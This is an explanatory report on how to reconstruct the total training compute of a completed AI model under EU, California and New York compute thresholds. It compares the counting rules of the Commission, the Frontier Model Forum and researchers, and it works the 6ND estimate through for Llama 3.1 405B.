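# Reconstructing the Total Compute of a Completed AI Training Run

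## Training runs, FLOP and legal thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Laws in the European Union and California, and from January 2027 in New York, attach duties to models whose training compute exceeds a stated threshold. Developers, regulators and outside analysts therefore sometimes need to establish the total for a model that already exists. The model itself is a file of numbers that doesn't record how many operations produced it, so the total has to come from other evidence, such as the size of the model and its training data, the hours its chips ran, or the electricity they used.

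### Inside a training run

A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, arranged in a structure called the architecture. Training exposes the model to a large amount of data and adjusts the parameters in response (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, each roughly the size of a word fragment. A large model may train on trillions of them.

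Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model's layers, multiplying and adding with the parameters in each layer to predict the next token at every position. It then compares the predictions with the real text and computes the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch. The backward pass works back through the layers to calculate, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. An update rule adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. The compute used in a step depends on how many parameters take part and how many tokens are processed, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a larger one trained on little.

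Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. Developers run it on accelerators, chips built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest runs use many thousands of accelerators for weeks or months.

Pretraining, the first stage of a run, teaches the model to predict text from a large and varied collection. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, selected dataset, such as written demonstrations of how to answer a question. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behavior more likely. Producing the attempts requires forward passes beyond those used to update the model. Trial runs, restarts and the generation of artificial training data also use compute, and the laws differ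 on how much of it counts toward the total.

### A total and a speed

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures a chip's speed rather than a total amount of computation.

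Heim and Koessler give an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s in a 16-bit number format. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at peak speed performs 312 × 10^12 × 604,800, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, in a week. At that rate, it would take about 53,000 A100s to reach 10^25 FLOP, the main EU threshold, in one week, or 5,300 to reach it in ten weeks. Real chips run well below peak speed, so an actual training run would need more chips or more time.

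Some legal commentary also confuses the two units. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". Under that definition, the 10^25 threshold would be the combined peak speed of about 32 billion A100s, which no developer would come near.

### The thresholds at the end of 2026

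Heim and Koessler defend compute as a legal threshold largely on practical grounds. It roughly tracks a model's capabilities, developers can estimate it before a run starts, outside parties such as cloud companies can verify it, and a high threshold exempts developers with small budgets. They recommend it only as a first filter, because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, objects that developers now also gain capability after training, by letting a model reason for longer or sample many answers, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP may do what would otherwise take 10^26. This is a serious objection about where to set the threshold and what crossing it means, but it doesn't affect whether a particular run crossed it.

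The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act gives no number for what qualifies, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, set an indicative criterion in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Under this criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, some models above the compute threshold may not be general enough to qualify, while some below it may be. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

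The Act itself sets a much higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training compute exceeds that amount. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from early 2025, put the cost of such a run at tens of millions of euros.

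The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that became applicable on July 27 (Mayer Brown, 2026). The amendments did not change the systemic-risk threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 51*. The same article requires the Commission to change the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and national governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The pressure for an update comes from the growth in training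 compute, which Heim and Koessler put at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a run ten times the size of today's largest is less than two years away.

Whether a model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP determines who has to argue the case about its status, but does not settle that status permanently. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

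The guidelines also set a relative threshold for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company ordinarily becomes a provider itself when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. The company may not have access to the original model's total. In that case, according to WilmerHale, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) otherwise.

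California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 1, 2026 to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, a substantially rewritten version that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

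The rewriting of New York's bill changed what an investigator there will have to prove. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), the original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a requirement that compute cost more than $100 million, whereas the final law adopts California's definition of a covered model. Spending is no longer a condition, but it can still serve as evidence of how much a developer computed.

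The US federal government used the same figure earlier. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The government also used the figure in an export rule on the weights of models trained above that threshold, which the Commerce Department withdrew in May 2025.

### From forecast to finding

Developers generally know in advance that a run will be large. Recital 112 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies early notice on the grounds that training takes planning and an upfront allocation of compute, so a provider can tell before the run ends whether the model will pass the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will, and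 must include the information that demonstrates this.

A notification submitted before a run ends is a forecast, and runs depart from their plans. Engineers may stop early because the model has stopped improving, add data, repeat part of the run after a hardware failure, or use far more compute for reinforcement learning than planned. An approved training plan with a compute limit isn't evidence of what the developer did either, because it only sets what the developer is allowed to do.

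Some models have no forecast to check. A provider may have expected to stay below the threshold and so not notified the Commission, which may still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it learns of it another way. Providers of general-purpose models that were already on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Many of those models finished training before the duties began, when developers had no legal reason to keep a count. The date a model crossed the threshold can matter as well as its final total. If a provider contests the systemic-risk classification and loses, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold, according to the Commission's FAQ, and that may be well before the end of training.

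The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The power to request documents matters most for reconstruction, because providers already have to keep technical documentation covering the computational resources and energy used in training, with exemptions for some open-source models. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand that documentation, and any further information it needs to assess compliance,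 by a set deadline. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

The first formal requests went out on August 24. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they reached more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The published account does not mention training compute. The lawyer Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, and that the AI Office expects every provider to have checked its models against the criteria for general-purpose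 AI and systemic risk. To do that properly, a provider needs an estimate of its own training compute.

It is uncertain how often the Office will test such estimates. The Office prefers informal technical dialogues with providers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail (European Commission, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026), so it will probably accept most figures as submitted and examine a few closely.

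### Who reconstructs, and from what

The developer is in the best position to reconstruct the total because it has the model's configuration, the count of tokens processed, the logs of every job on its cluster and the bills. Its difficulty is mostly bookkeeping, since the records may be spread across several teams and some may no longer exist. It also has an interest in what the total turns out to be. The EU guidelines let it estimate from hardware use or from the model's architecture, within a 30% margin of error.

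A regulator relies on the records it requests, so it has to know what to ask for and how to notice gaps in what it receives. It can also look for confirmation outside the company. Heim and Koessler point out that cloud providers can verify how much compute a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

Outside analysts have only public evidence: technical reports, downloadable models, company announcements and news of chip purchases. They can still learn a lot from it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that by July 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP. Another 126 were possibly above that figure, which is a fair indication of how often public evidence is insufficient to tell.

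All three draw on the same few kinds of evidence. The model's architecture and the number of training tokens determine how many operations the training mathematics required. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example in which Commission experts used this method to estimate 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the general-purpose threshold, for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. An investigator can calculate how many operations the hardware performed from logs of accelerator-hours (one accelerator in use for one hour), the chips' peak speed, and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Cloud invoices show how much chip time somebody paid for. An inventory of the chips a developer owned or rented sets an upper limit on what it could have computed in a given period. Electricity records set another, because a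 data center cannot run more chips than its power supply can support.

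## Which computation counts as training

Calculating a total from logs and token counts requires deciding which operations to include. A developer usually uses compute for the final run, its trial runs, generating training data, building other models that grade or teach the main one, and testing the result. All of this work may run on the same chips in the same month. When the EU drafted the AI Act, the choice of what to include made little difference, because pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Developers now rely much more on the other activities, and the same records can give totals that differ by a factor of three.

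### Four counting rules

In the EU, the rule with legal weight is Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, including one being checked against the 10^23 criterion, only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters count. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider must calculate cumulative training compute, which includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This wording builds on recital 111, an explanatory passage in the AI Act that lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. A model can therefore have two correct totals, and only the cumulative one should be compared with 10^25.

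The annex then works through examples. Cumulative training compute includes the forward passes that generated private synthetic data, and the training of any model whose parameters went into this one. It need not include:

- the generation of publicly accessible synthetic data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations
- experiments that helped only through what people learned from them
- the training of distillation teachers and reward models
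- activation recomputation, which repeats part of the forward pass to save memory

Three months before the final guidelines, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) counted work that was part of training or fed directly into it. It made no exception for public synthetic data and had no explicit rule on distillation. According to the final annex, the exclusions may change again as technology evolves. In April 2026, the Commission's publication page for the guidelines still offered only the July 2025 text.

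The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose guidance reflects a consensus among several leading developers, has a shorter and narrower rule. Its *Measuring Training Compute* (2024) excludes activation recomputation and any version or branch of the model that the developer discards. If a developer trains several components separately and then trains them together, they count as one model and all the compute is included. A chat model and a separate safety filter that only run side by side count as two models, each with its own total. Approximations are acceptable if they change the total by less than 5%. When several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer needs to report only the best of them in each period, for example every six months. *Measuring Training Compute* has no rule for synthetic data, distillation or reward models, so developers have to infer one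 from its reasoning.

*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting work if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to that model and depend on its current state. It also suggests that developers estimate the total both from the architecture and from chip use, and take the geometric mean. Under its proposal, developers don't need to track in detail work that together makes up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The study is advice and does not represent the Commission's position.

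The question about the model's current state separates training signals that only this model can use from data that any developer could reuse. The study's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so the search used more than 500 times as much compute as the learning. All of this compute counts as training, because the positions matched the program's skill at that moment and would have been worth much less to another program. By the same reasoning, the compute a language model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning also counts.

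*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles that count everything upstream of the final system except openly available resources and work done only for safety. The principles are meant to give developers fewer ways to game a threshold without penalizing them for reducing risk.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an even wider definition, which counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, including data preparation. If an input came from another AI model, the count continues back into that model's training and stops only where a person significantly changed the material. Ordinary web text now contains a lot of AI output, so a strict count would include the training of models at many other companies, whose records no investigator could obtain.

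### Number formats

There is little dispute that arithmetic precision should not affect the count. Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths, commonly 32, 16 or 8 bits, and halving the length typically doubles the number of operations a chip can perform per second. The European Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count each operation once, whatever the format. The Forum's reason is that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations. Erben and colleagues add that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

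Lower-precision operations therefore count in full. If a developer moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and runs the same chips at the same utilization for the same time, its training compute doubles. An investigator who estimates compute from chip time still has to know the number format, because the chips' peak speed depends on it.

Integer arithmetic is less settled. The Forum's principle and California's threshold cover both integer and floating-point operations, but the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, and the annex has no rule for a run that uses integers. Erben and colleagues also suggest one exception to equal counting, which is to divide the count by about 38 for BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with additions on very short numbers. They derive that factor from the energy per operation, not the number of operations, so it would bring back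 the discount for low precision that their own rule forbids.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generated. In an example from the European Commission, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10. The finished dataset contains only a tenth of the samples, so an investigator needs the generation logs to account for the rest.

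The annex also excludes failed synthetic data generation experiments whose results the developer discards. If the developer keeps 10 samples out of 100, the compute for all 100 counts, and if it keeps none, none of the compute counts. The annex doesn't specify whether this test applies to a single prompt, a job or a whole campaign. A developer that ran twenty generation campaigns and used the output of three could therefore argue that the other seventeen were failed experiments, and a regulator could answer that all twenty were one search for good data.

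The exemption for public data is also easy to apply too broadly. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet. That makes sense for a developer that collected the data without knowing its origin, but not for one that generated the data itself and has the logs. As worded, however, the exemption lets a developer leave out the compute used to generate a synthetic dataset if it publishes that dataset.

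Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, because any developer could train on that data, as with human writing, and because an auditor can't reliably tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which model. They also want to treat companies that generate their own data the same as companies that buy it. But they concede that recital 111 names synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Their exclusion would therefore require a change to the EU rule, and a total calculated under the present rule has to include this compute.

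Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind policy writers, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about 25% as much compute as pretraining it. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because the model is known for its heavy use of such data. At that ratio, and leaving other work aside, a developer whose pretraining took between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP would cross the EU threshold only if it counted the compute used to generate synthetic data.

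Phi-4 also shows how hard the evidence can be to get. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the synthetic data, and OpenAI has not published that model's size, so an outsider can only estimate how much compute each generated token took. The European Commission's April draft allowed reasonable, documented estimates when a provider used somebody else's model or didn't know how many samples had been rejected. The July text has no such passage, but it lets providers choose any estimation method within the general error margin. Public databases are not much help, because Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its estimates of training compute, as did the revoked US executive order. A model listed just below 10^25 may therefore be above it under the EU rule.

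### Teachers and reward models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student often learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. Epoch AI divides the compute into training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce those probabilities.

Everyone counts the student's training. The European Commission expressly excludes the teacher's training. It does not list running the teacher among its exclusions, so that computation presumably counts under the general rule, which covers whatever contributed to capabilities. When the teacher no longer changes, Erben and colleagues likewise count its forward passes but not its training.

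Casper and colleagues count the teacher's training as well, because otherwise a developer could train a very large model, keep it in-house, and release a distilled one with a small total. They credited the Commission's draft with counting teachers, but the final guidelines don't count them. DistilBERT, an early example of a distilled model, is a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting the teacher would make DistilBERT's total more than thirty times larger.

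The Act partly addresses this loophole. Recital 97, which the European Commission reproduced in its consultation, exempts some purely internal uses of models, but not of models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer may therefore have obligations for a teacher above 10^25 FLOP, even if it uses the teacher only internally. The student, which is the model the public uses, would still be below the threshold.

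The exemption for teachers also seems to depend on how the student began. Under the annex, if a developer builds a model from existing parameters, the compute used to train those parameters counts. If a developer removes some of the teacher's layers and trains the rest to imitate the original, the student inherits part of the teacher's parameters, so the teacher's training compute appears to count. It would not count if the student started from random parameters and learned from the same teacher. The two students could perform equally well even though their totals differ by the teacher's entire training compute, so an investigator has to find out what a student's parameters were at the start of training.

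The European Commission leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning, and value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going. Erben and colleagues also leave out a reward model's training compute if the reward model is fixed, but they count both models when two models improve each other during training. By that reasoning, a value function that learns alongside the main model should count too.

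Epoch AI objects that policies overlook a substantial investment here. A laboratory may generate millions of responses to build a reward model, and OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Erben and colleagues respond with the example of Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of its training, a pool of outside models wrote answers, a capable model such as GPT-4o graded them, and Tülu learned to prefer the better ones. Erben and colleagues count the learning and the passes through a frozen copy of Tülu, which together took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train the original model. They leave out the graders' training because nobody can say how much of GPT-4o's training to assign to a set of grades.

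### Discarded branches and merged models

Developers often continue training from the same point in several ways, with different data or settings, and keep the version that works best. The Frontier Model Forum excludes the compute used for the other versions because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare such experiments to insights from earlier research, which every new model uses but no one counts toward its total compute. By the same logic, if training becomes unstable and engineers restart from a copy saved a week earlier, the total excludes that week's compute, although the accelerator-hour logs still include it.

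The European Commission reaches much the same result by exempting compute that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans". The exemption as written may not apply if an automated system runs the experiments and adjusts the training recipe itself, because no human has learned the lesson.

If the developer later merges a branch into the final model, the Commission counts the compute that trained every model in the merge. Merging combines the models' parameters, usually by averaging them. Erben and colleagues also count every model, but they count a shared base model only once. The annex doesn't mention shared bases, though counting one twice would add operations that no chip performed. When a developer averages copies saved at different points in a single run, the merge adds almost no compute.

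The rules differ much more when a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. If ten models each took 10^25 FLOP to train, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving 10^25 FLOP, because combining existing capabilities does not necessarily create new ones. The European Commission's rule on existing parameters gives 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues admit that a developer could hide compute this way and say regulators may have to reconsider if that happens.

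### Recomputation, evaluations and safety training

Activation recomputation makes the chips do more work without changing the resulting model. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both leave it out of their totals, so two developers that train identical models report identical totals even if one had less memory and repeated more calculations. Anyone who calculates the total from chip logs has to subtract the repeated work.

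The Commission also leaves out evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, if the work is purely diagnostic. But a team may collect the bad answers from red-teaming and train the model to avoid them. The forward passes that produced those answers then closely resemble the generation of private synthetic data. Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction when they count active learning, where a developer selects new training data according to the model's current performance.

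Only Casper and colleagues exempt training done purely for safety, so that a threshold doesn't give developers a reason to do less of it. The Commission's annex includes any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, whatever its purpose. Erben and colleagues warn against an exemption because safety and capability training are often hard to tell apart, and the same technique can improve both. Safety training probably uses relatively little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of supervised fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and a safety dataset would normally be only part of such a stage. An exemption would therefore rarely change whether a model crosses a threshold, but it would require the developer and regulator to agree on the purpose of every dataset.

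### One run, four totals

The table applies the four rules to the records of an invented developer that distills a model from a larger one, trains it partly on private synthetic data and merges in a second branch before the final fine-tuning. Compute is in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10.

| Work | Amount | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
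|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the final model | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with the model's own attempts | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Safety-only fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second branch, merged into the model | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Private synthetic data, 10 samples kept per 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
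| Running the teacher | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Training the teacher | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Discarded branches | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Activation recomputation | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Safety evaluations | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27.2** | **11.2** | **8.5** | **9.4** | **27.0** |

The model is above the threshold under two of the rules and below it under the other two, although nobody disputes the records. Under the Commission's rule, it is above the threshold only because the discarded synthetic samples count. If the developer counted only the tenth of the samples that it kept, the total would fall from 11.2 to 9.6.

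Some entries depend on interpretation. The Forum does not specify whether to count synthetic data or running the teacher. The zeros for both in its column assume that "training compute" means operations that train the model itself. A developer that counted both would reach 11.2, the same as the Commission. The column for Casper and colleagues includes recomputation because of a literal reading of "everything upstream", and without it their total would be 25.8. The teacher's training makes up nearly half of that column, so whether a developer distilled its model can affect the total more than all the smaller items together.

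### The dispute over scope

Casper and colleagues criticize the Forum's exclusions for letting a developer leave out much of a project's computation. In the invented run, the Forum's rule counts less than a third of it. A developer that knows which categories are exempt can also move work into them, for instance by training a teacher model instead of a larger final model. The Forum represents companies that the thresholds are likely to cover, which is a reason to examine its exclusions closely.

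Those exclusions have support outside the industry, since Erben and colleagues arrive at a similar list. They argue that the count is meant to indicate what one model can do, and a regulator learns little about that from work that never enters the model. Counting such work could also discourage useful methods like merging two models, which adds their compute together without a proportional gain in capability. And they see no reliable way to convert compute spent on an outside model into an improvement in this one. Part of this disagreement is about how well compute tracks capability or risk, which cannot be settled by choosing a counting rule.

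The case for a wide rule is weakest for discarded branches. A laboratory's experiments may inform ten later models. Including all the experiments' compute in each model's total counts the same operations ten times, and any way of dividing it up is arbitrary. A narrow rule is hardest to defend when it excludes teacher models. A distilled student may learn from its teacher's output at every step, so the teacher's training is hardly comparable to a general lesson from old research. Erben and colleagues are right that nobody can measure how much capability the teacher passed on, but the teacher's developer can reconstruct its training compute as for any other model.

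The two approaches also need different evidence. A wide rule is easier to apply when the records cover a whole cluster, such as total accelerator-hours, because the investigator has less to subtract. It is harder to apply when the teacher model or the data came from another company. A narrow rule needs only one developer's records, but somebody has to sort the jobs one by one, and Erben and colleagues note that measurements of hardware use alone can't show which operations went to which technique. If the developer didn't label its jobs at the time, the investigator may be able to establish the wide total but not the narrow one.

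An approved training plan with a compute limit therefore has to name its counting rule. Otherwise, under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the hypothetical developer could truthfully report 8.5 × 10^24 while a regulator correctly calculated 1.12 × 10^25. A developer that records each kind of work separately, as in the table, can recalculate its total under whichever rule applies, including any later version of the Commission's rule.

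## Counting operations from parameters and tokens

Anyone who knows a model's design and how much data it processed can estimate its training compute without any information about the chips. For most language models, the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters that process each token, and D is the number of tokens the model processed during training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate to study how language models improve with size. The European Commission's guidelines give the same formula for large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. An investigator applies the formula separately to each stage that the counting rule includes, then adds the results.

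### Why the factor is six

Almost all the parameters of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, are entries in matrices. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer multiplies that list by its matrices. This uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, which has a million parameters, takes about two million operations per token. A forward pass through N parameters therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

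The backward pass makes two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the loss changes with each parameter, which the update rule uses. The other finds how the loss changes with each input to the matrix, which the layer below uses to continue the backward pass. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* says each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about 4N operations, and the two passes together take about 6N.

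The formula omits the parameter update because it happens once per batch, not once per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on batches of 16 million tokens for most of the run. For each of those batches, the forward and backward passes took about 96 million operations per parameter, and the update added perhaps a few dozen.

The formula also leaves out activation recomputation, which neither the EU nor the Frontier Model Forum requires developers to count. Recomputing all activations would add another forward pass and raise the chips' work from 6N to 8N operations per token, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a 2026 guide to compute accounting.

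Some papers and programs count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, because chips can perform both in one instruction. Chip makers count them as two when they state peak speeds, and so does *Estimation*, Epoch AI's description of how it builds its model database. An investigator has to double any figure that counts the two as one.

### Defining N and D

D counts every token each time the model trains on it, so it can be much larger than the dataset. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters that trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs, or complete passes through the data. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset as D would give 9.5 × 10^20 FLOP, 164 times too low.

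D also includes tokens that the model reads but does not learn to predict. When Meta fine-tuned Llama 3, it calculated the loss only on the answers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model still had to process the prompts to predict the answers, so the prompt tokens count toward D.

If only the size of the text is recorded, the estimated token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token and Llama 2's averages 3.17, so the same text would give about 24% more tokens with Llama 2's.

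N should include the parameters used in arithmetic for each token. In a dense model, the main parameters this leaves out are those in the input embedding, a table that stores one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a row in this table, which takes essentially no operations. An output matrix of the same size converts the final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This takes 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass, so the output matrix is included in N. Some models use a single matrix for both purposes, and its parameters count once.

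Published figures for N do not all follow this definition. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that Kaplan and colleagues excluded embeddings from N, while the later Chinchilla study used total parameters. The difference is large for small models. The input and output vocabulary matrices made up 15–67% of all parameters in the models tested by *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), compared with about 1% in Llama 3.1 405B.

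Embeddings can therefore matter at the EU's 10^23 FLOP criterion, where small models are common. The European Commission calculates 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens. If a quarter of those parameters were in a separate input embedding table, the remaining 450 million would give 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just below the criterion. If the model also used that table to produce its output, the total would stay at 1.3 × 10^23.

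### Attention and long sequences

Attention lets each token in a transformer draw on the tokens before it, by comparing it with each of them and then combining their information. These steps multiply values computed from the tokens by each other instead of by parameters, so 6ND does not count them.

For each earlier token, the comparison takes about 2 × width operations per layer, where width is the length of the list that represents a token. Combining the information takes about the same again. In a sequence of T tokens, a token has on average T/2 tokens before it, so the forward pass takes about 2 × T × width operations per layer. Including the backward pass triples this:

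Attention per token ≈ 6 × layers × T × width

Some formulas give twice as many operations for comparing tokens. The layer table in Epoch AI's guide, for example, counts each token's comparisons with all T tokens, including the later ones that a text-predicting model cannot use. Some software performs these extra operations and discards the results. An investigator comparing two detailed counts should check whether each includes them.

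In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, N is about 12 × layers × width². Dividing the attention term by 6N gives a simple ratio:

Attention ÷ 6N ≈ T ÷ (12 × width)

For a model with a width of 16,384, attention adds about 4% to the rest of the computation at 8,192 tokens per sequence, 67% at 131,072, and 100% at about 197,000. These percentages are larger for narrower models, so *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies small models that may have long contexts, keeps the attention term in its compute formula.

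A footnote in the European Commission's guidelines mistakenly says 6ND is suitable when the number of parameters is much larger than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The test in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, which the guidelines cite, uses the model's width instead. Almost every model passes the Commission's version, because even a small one has hundreds of millions of parameters and no context is billions of tokens long. A provider that relied on the footnote could leave out attention even when attention accounted for half the computation.

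### Llama 3.1 405B in full

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives nearly all the inputs. The model has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In each layer, the attention matrices have 0.57 billion parameters. The feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, has three matrices of 16,384 by 53,248, or 2.62 billion parameters. The 126 layers total 401.6 billion parameters. The input table and the output matrix add 2.1 billion each, bringing the total to 405.8 billion, which matches the model's name.

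Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25.

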